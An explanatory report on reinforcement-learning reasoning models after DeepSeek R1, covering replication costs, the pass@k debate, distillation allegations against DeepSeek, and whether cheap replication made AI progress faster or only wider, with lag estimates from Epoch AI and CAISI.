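An RL run that clearly passed R1 in mathematics needed a far larger base model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model built by the Chinese company Ant Group, using 320 Nvidia H200 chips. After the first RL stage, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, and later stages raised its score to about 94%. The published tests cover only mathematics.

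This run also needed additions to the recipe. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In tests on a 104-billion-parameter model, this mismatch made training collapse within about 800 steps until the team corrected for it. Removing the drift penalty also caused a collapse, although *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DAPO* had both worked without it. The recipe is easy to describe, but its results depend on details that vary between setups.

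*Ring-Zero* also repeated DeepSeek's comparison of RL and distillation. The 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.2% through its own RL and 86.2% through distillation from the larger model.

| Model | Starting point | Compute or amount of training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7 H100-hours | 56.7% |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 traces, 8 GPUs | 52.7% |
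| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Under $30 | Puzzles only |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | About 9.8 million answers | 48.1% |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | About 2.6 million answers kept | 50% |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first stage | Ling-2.5-1T | 320 H200s | 89.1% |
| R1 | V3-Base | 147,000 H800-hours | 79.8% |

### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

If 1,000 examples or $30 of chip time can make a model reason, the training may be drawing on something the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* answers is right. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt has

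pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% success rate appears incapable when judged on a single attempt, but it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

The RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. RL had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but it could no longer solve a few others. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the student did not have.

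A model could guess an AIME answer by luck, since it is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024 it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

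In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so this gain, too, must have come from abilities the model already had. The team traced much of it to the model's tendency to reason in computer code, which works well for this model. The training algorithm's limit on updates happened to reinforce that tendency. Llama and OLMo models, which lack it, gained little or got worse.

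Open R1, s1, TinyZero, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DAPO* all started from Qwen2.5 models, so some of their success could be peculiar to Qwen. Qwen cannot explain all of it, since DeepSeek and Ant Group obtained large gains on their own base models, and *DAPO* reports a rise on AIME from near zero to 50%, which is much harder to get from a change of style.

Some researchers also disputed the conclusion that RL adds nothing new. The main experiments behind it used models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of which had gone through fairly short RL runs. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5B model with RL for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model reliably solved some problems, especially logic puzzles, that the starting model had failed on every attempt. However, the starting model was a distilled R1 model, so it had already learned to reason from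 a stronger teacher.

Tang and colleagues found support for both sides in their trillion-parameter run. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They interpret this as a period of discovery followed by a longer period of sharpening. But they also say that RL cannot supply mathematical concepts missing from pre-training, and so they concede much of the original point.

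The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem, because a user with a new problem has no answer key for picking the one correct attempt out of 256. Muennighoff and colleagues found that voting over 64 answers from the model they started from still did not match s1-32B. Raising a success rate from 1% to 60% is a large gain in usable ability, even if the model could already produce the right answer occasionally.

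Where the ability comes from matters for cost. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier for V3, the 32B version needed about 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than V3 itself. At V3's cost per operation, that is about $6 million of chip time. The 3B version behind TinyZero would have cost about $550,000, some 18,000 times the $30 that made the headlines. These figures are rough, but they show that Alibaba had already paid most of the cost of these replications before giving its models away.

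### The claim that R1 was itself a copy

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish the evidence. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service in the autumn of 2024.

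During *Nature*'s review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Gibney reported. According to the published supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, including the pages with OpenAI-written answers mentioned earlier. The supplement's explicit denial that DeepSeek deliberately included OpenAI's output covers only the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

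Some indirect copying is therefore certain, though the same is probably true of most models trained on web data by 2024. Deliberate copying of o1's reasoning is less likely, because OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought. DeepSeek could have collected final answers and summaries, but not the long reasoning that distillation normally uses. The independent RL runs also weaken the case for deliberate copying, since they achieved large gains by rewarding correct answers, without a teacher's reasoning to imitate. They show that DeepSeek did not need to copy o1, although it may still have done so.

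The American companies made more specific allegations in February 2026. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had used third parties to disguise their access. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, over 150,000 of them by DeepSeek. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training data for distillation. Anthropic said it had identified the developers from IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies, and had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers.

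Outsiders cannot check these claims because the logs are private, and both accusers compete with DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to reporters. Its alleged share was only about 1% of the exchanges, but even that could matter, since 150,000 exchanges is 150 times the number of examples that s1 used. The allegations mainly concern DeepSeek's conduct after R1, so they are better evidence of how it may have trained later models than of how it trained R1.

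## Whether cheap replication made progress faster or only wider

R1's low cost and quick imitation could have made AI progress faster, wider, or both. Progress is faster if the frontier, meaning the most capable models, reaches a given level sooner than it otherwise would have. It is wider if the diffusion lag shrinks, so that other developers reach that level sooner after the frontier does. Suppose that without R1, OpenAI would have reached some level in June 2027 and its rivals a year later. Progress is faster if R1 brings OpenAI's date forward to March, and only wider if OpenAI still gets there in June but its rivals follow in October.

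### The case for faster

Amodei argues that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the whole saving on training a smarter model, because better models are so valuable. In his example, doubling compute efficiency cuts the cost of training a model that solves 60% of a set of coding tasks from $100 million to $50 million. A company with $100 million will still spend it all and get a better model. He expected American and Chinese developers to use DeepSeek's efficiency improvements this way, in training runs costing billions of dollars.

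A rough calculation gives the size of the possible speed-up. If effective compute (spending multiplied by efficiency) grows by a factor of *g* each year, a new multiplier of *m* brings later levels forward by

ln *m* / ln *g* years.

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If training budgets grow as fast as Anthropic's total, and better algorithms add the fourfold annual gain that Amodei guessed, effective compute grows 16-fold a year (*g* = 16). A 2x multiplier then saves ln 2 / ln 16 = 0.25 years, or three months. This is a one-time gain, and a company that had already found the same improvement gains nothing.

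A public recipe also lets more people work on the problem, but how much this helps depends on whether they have chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46% (a factor of 2^0.55). But the model describes researchers who share their results and chips. New researchers outside OpenAI speed up its progress only if they publish something useful that OpenAI did not already know.

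Competition may also shorten the time between releases. A week after R1 came out, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. Amodei worried about the same pressure between countries, saying in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have economic and military reasons to keep pushing, and nothing would hold them back. However, companies can move a release date more easily than they can speed up research, and launching a finished model earlier makes it public sooner without making the underlying work go any faster.

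### The case for wider only

OpenAI had the method first and did not need R1 to develop o3, the successor to o1. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, o3 gets 147.3 and the improved R1 of May 2025 gets 142.2. Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many other companies had also found that RL greatly improved reasoning, and he considered R1 much less interesting as engineering than V3.

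Followers also usually pay less because they know the method works, can skip some dead ends, and buy their computing after efficiency has improved. This happened before R1 and without open recipes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much, according to Amodei. Open-weight developers were also following closely. By December 2024, V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's average of four tests, with 94.1 against 95.5.

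Amodei calculated that DeepSeek's savings were on trend. If he was right, anyone who had already allowed for the trend had no reason to change a forecast. He wrote that DeepSeek's releases did not change his own, which was that AI smarter than almost all people at almost all tasks would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. His concern was how widely the technology would spread, specifically whether China would have such systems at the same time as the United States.

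### Amodei's crossover prediction

In January 2025 every company was still spending little on the RL stage. Amodei thought spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could build a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and predicted it would be brief. Companies were already working to raise their RL budgets to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions, and he expected most of them to fall behind as spending grew.

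RL did go on to supply much of the frontier's improvement. The evidence comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it does not depend on the RL that comes afterwards. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published the company's loss figures after OpenAI had published its own. The comparison is set out in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article:

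| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four but scored below both reasoning models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise attributes much of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

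None of this shows what the RL cost. Total spending certainly grew. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You. Yet individual training runs stayed smaller than many outsiders assumed. According to 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would use about 33 times as many operations as V3 and cost about $190 million at V3's cost per operation. The true cost could be higher, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

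A well-funded follower could afford a run of that size but would have more trouble paying for the research behind it. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it.

### How far behind the followers are

DeepSeek's record fits the prediction fairly well. R1 appeared 130 days after a proprietary model first reached its level, according to Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025, scored 146.5 on the Epoch AI index, just below o3, which OpenAI had released seven and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took about a sixteenth as much computing power to train as GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

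DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported that it matched American models released about two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests, some with non-public questions, and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's method treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

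p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The center fits these values to all the results at once and converts ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

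By 2026, DeepSeek had nearly closed the gap on short problems with checkable answers, but it was well behind on longer work with software tools. In mathematics, the subject R1 was best known for, V4 Pro scored 96 to 97% on three competition tests and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of hard cybersecurity challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

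Other Chinese developers did better than DeepSeek. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one ranking of front-end coding.

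In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did not find a smaller gap.

| Date of estimate | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models, average | 3 months |
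| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The differences between rows come at least partly from the choice of tests. A developer can tune its model to public benchmarks, and Chinese models tend to score worse on CAISI's private ones. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind, simply because no better open model had come out.

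The prediction that most companies would soon drop out has failed so far. Almost two years after R1, several developers with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic were releasing strong reasoning models, and the best were three to eight months behind. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese developers evading export controls and distilling American models. It thinks closing off both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei's argument would then still hold, since spending keeps rivals away only if they cannot copy the result. But nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the followers' progress came from copying.

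Whether the diffusion lag has shrunk since R1 is less clear. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024, before o1 and R1. The later flagships he lists were 64 to 175 days behind. The average lag measured by Epoch AI rose slightly, from three months to four, and the capability gap grew from about seven points to eight. More companies now follow the frontier closely, but outside cybersecurity these measurements do not show a shorter lag.

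All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its capability index, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by December, scored 179.4. Its November internal model scored 186.3. The diffusion lag is longer than the table shows if it is measured from when a laboratory first has a capability internally.

### Whether the frontier itself sped up

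Frontier progress accelerated before R1's release, so R1 did not start the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and dated the change to April 2024. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning at the leading companies. R1 may have helped to sustain the faster pace, but these data cannot separate its effect from the effects of everything else the companies were doing.

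Progress also accelerated at Anthropic over the past year, and METR attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI doing part of the research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for their experiments.

The best support for the claim that cheap replication made progress faster is Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress. He says that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so much that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. If ideas matter that much, publishing a good one could in principle advance the frontier, but only if the leading developers lacked it, and they already had RL for reasoning.

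Falling costs at a fixed level of capability mainly support the claim that progress became wider. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent on price and performance, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. Neither model was at the frontier, so users gained a cheaper way to do what better models could already do.

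### What Liang Wenfeng wants DeepSeek to do

DeepSeek could still speed up progress if it reached something new before the American companies did, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says this is the aim. In interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, he put research ahead of products and said the company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. In the 2024 interview he also said DeepSeek would not turn to closed models.

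The unconfirmed transcript of Liang's May 2026 meeting with investors gives a more detailed plan. According to ChinaTalk, Liang calls AGI the "main quest" and counts chain-of-thought reasoning and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) as part of it. The next problem in the plan is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge after training, which Liang thinks today's agents are limited by lacking. In the translation published by The Lowdown, a newsletter on Asian technology, he admits nobody has found a method that works.

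He wants each new model to be useful to DeepSeek first, by helping the company build the next one faster. At the time of the meeting, its models could do this only by working with people. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he thinks progress may become non-linear once AI speeds up AI research. He sees no limit yet to scaling language models. ChinaTalk notes that the possible dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

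Liang's near-term expectations are closer to the view that cheap replication made progress wider rather than faster. ChinaTalk interprets him as expecting the United States to keep its lead in capability for now while China drives down the price of AI, as it did with manufactured goods. He also seems to assume that future systems, including AGI, will be open. If DeepSeek solved continual learning and published the method, leading labs and their followers would get it at almost the same time.

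Liang attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to scarcity. He says American companies have not become as good at cutting costs because they have not needed to. In 2024 he named the embargo on advanced chips as DeepSeek's main problem, and computing power appears again in the transcript as a major constraint. The Lowdown's selection does not quantify the gap with the United States. The figure of $100 billion for each leading company comes from an investor's question, not Liang's answer.

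He also describes limits other than chips. Asked about post-training, the stage that includes RL, he says the gap lies mainly in high-quality labeled data, which Chinese companies had pursued seriously for only about six months. He expected the industry to need about a year, and more money or chips would not speed this up much. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data. In his view, exploratory research needs few chips because it is short of ideas.

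Liang's position on outside money has changed more than his goal. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds in the short term and that money had never been its problem. By May 2026 it had completed its first external round, worth 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. Liang supplied 40% himself, and other investors supplied the remaining 30 billion yuan or so. He told them that DeepSeek had to make money because the government would not give it a cent, and that if technical progress stopped, it could survive by selling access to its existing models.
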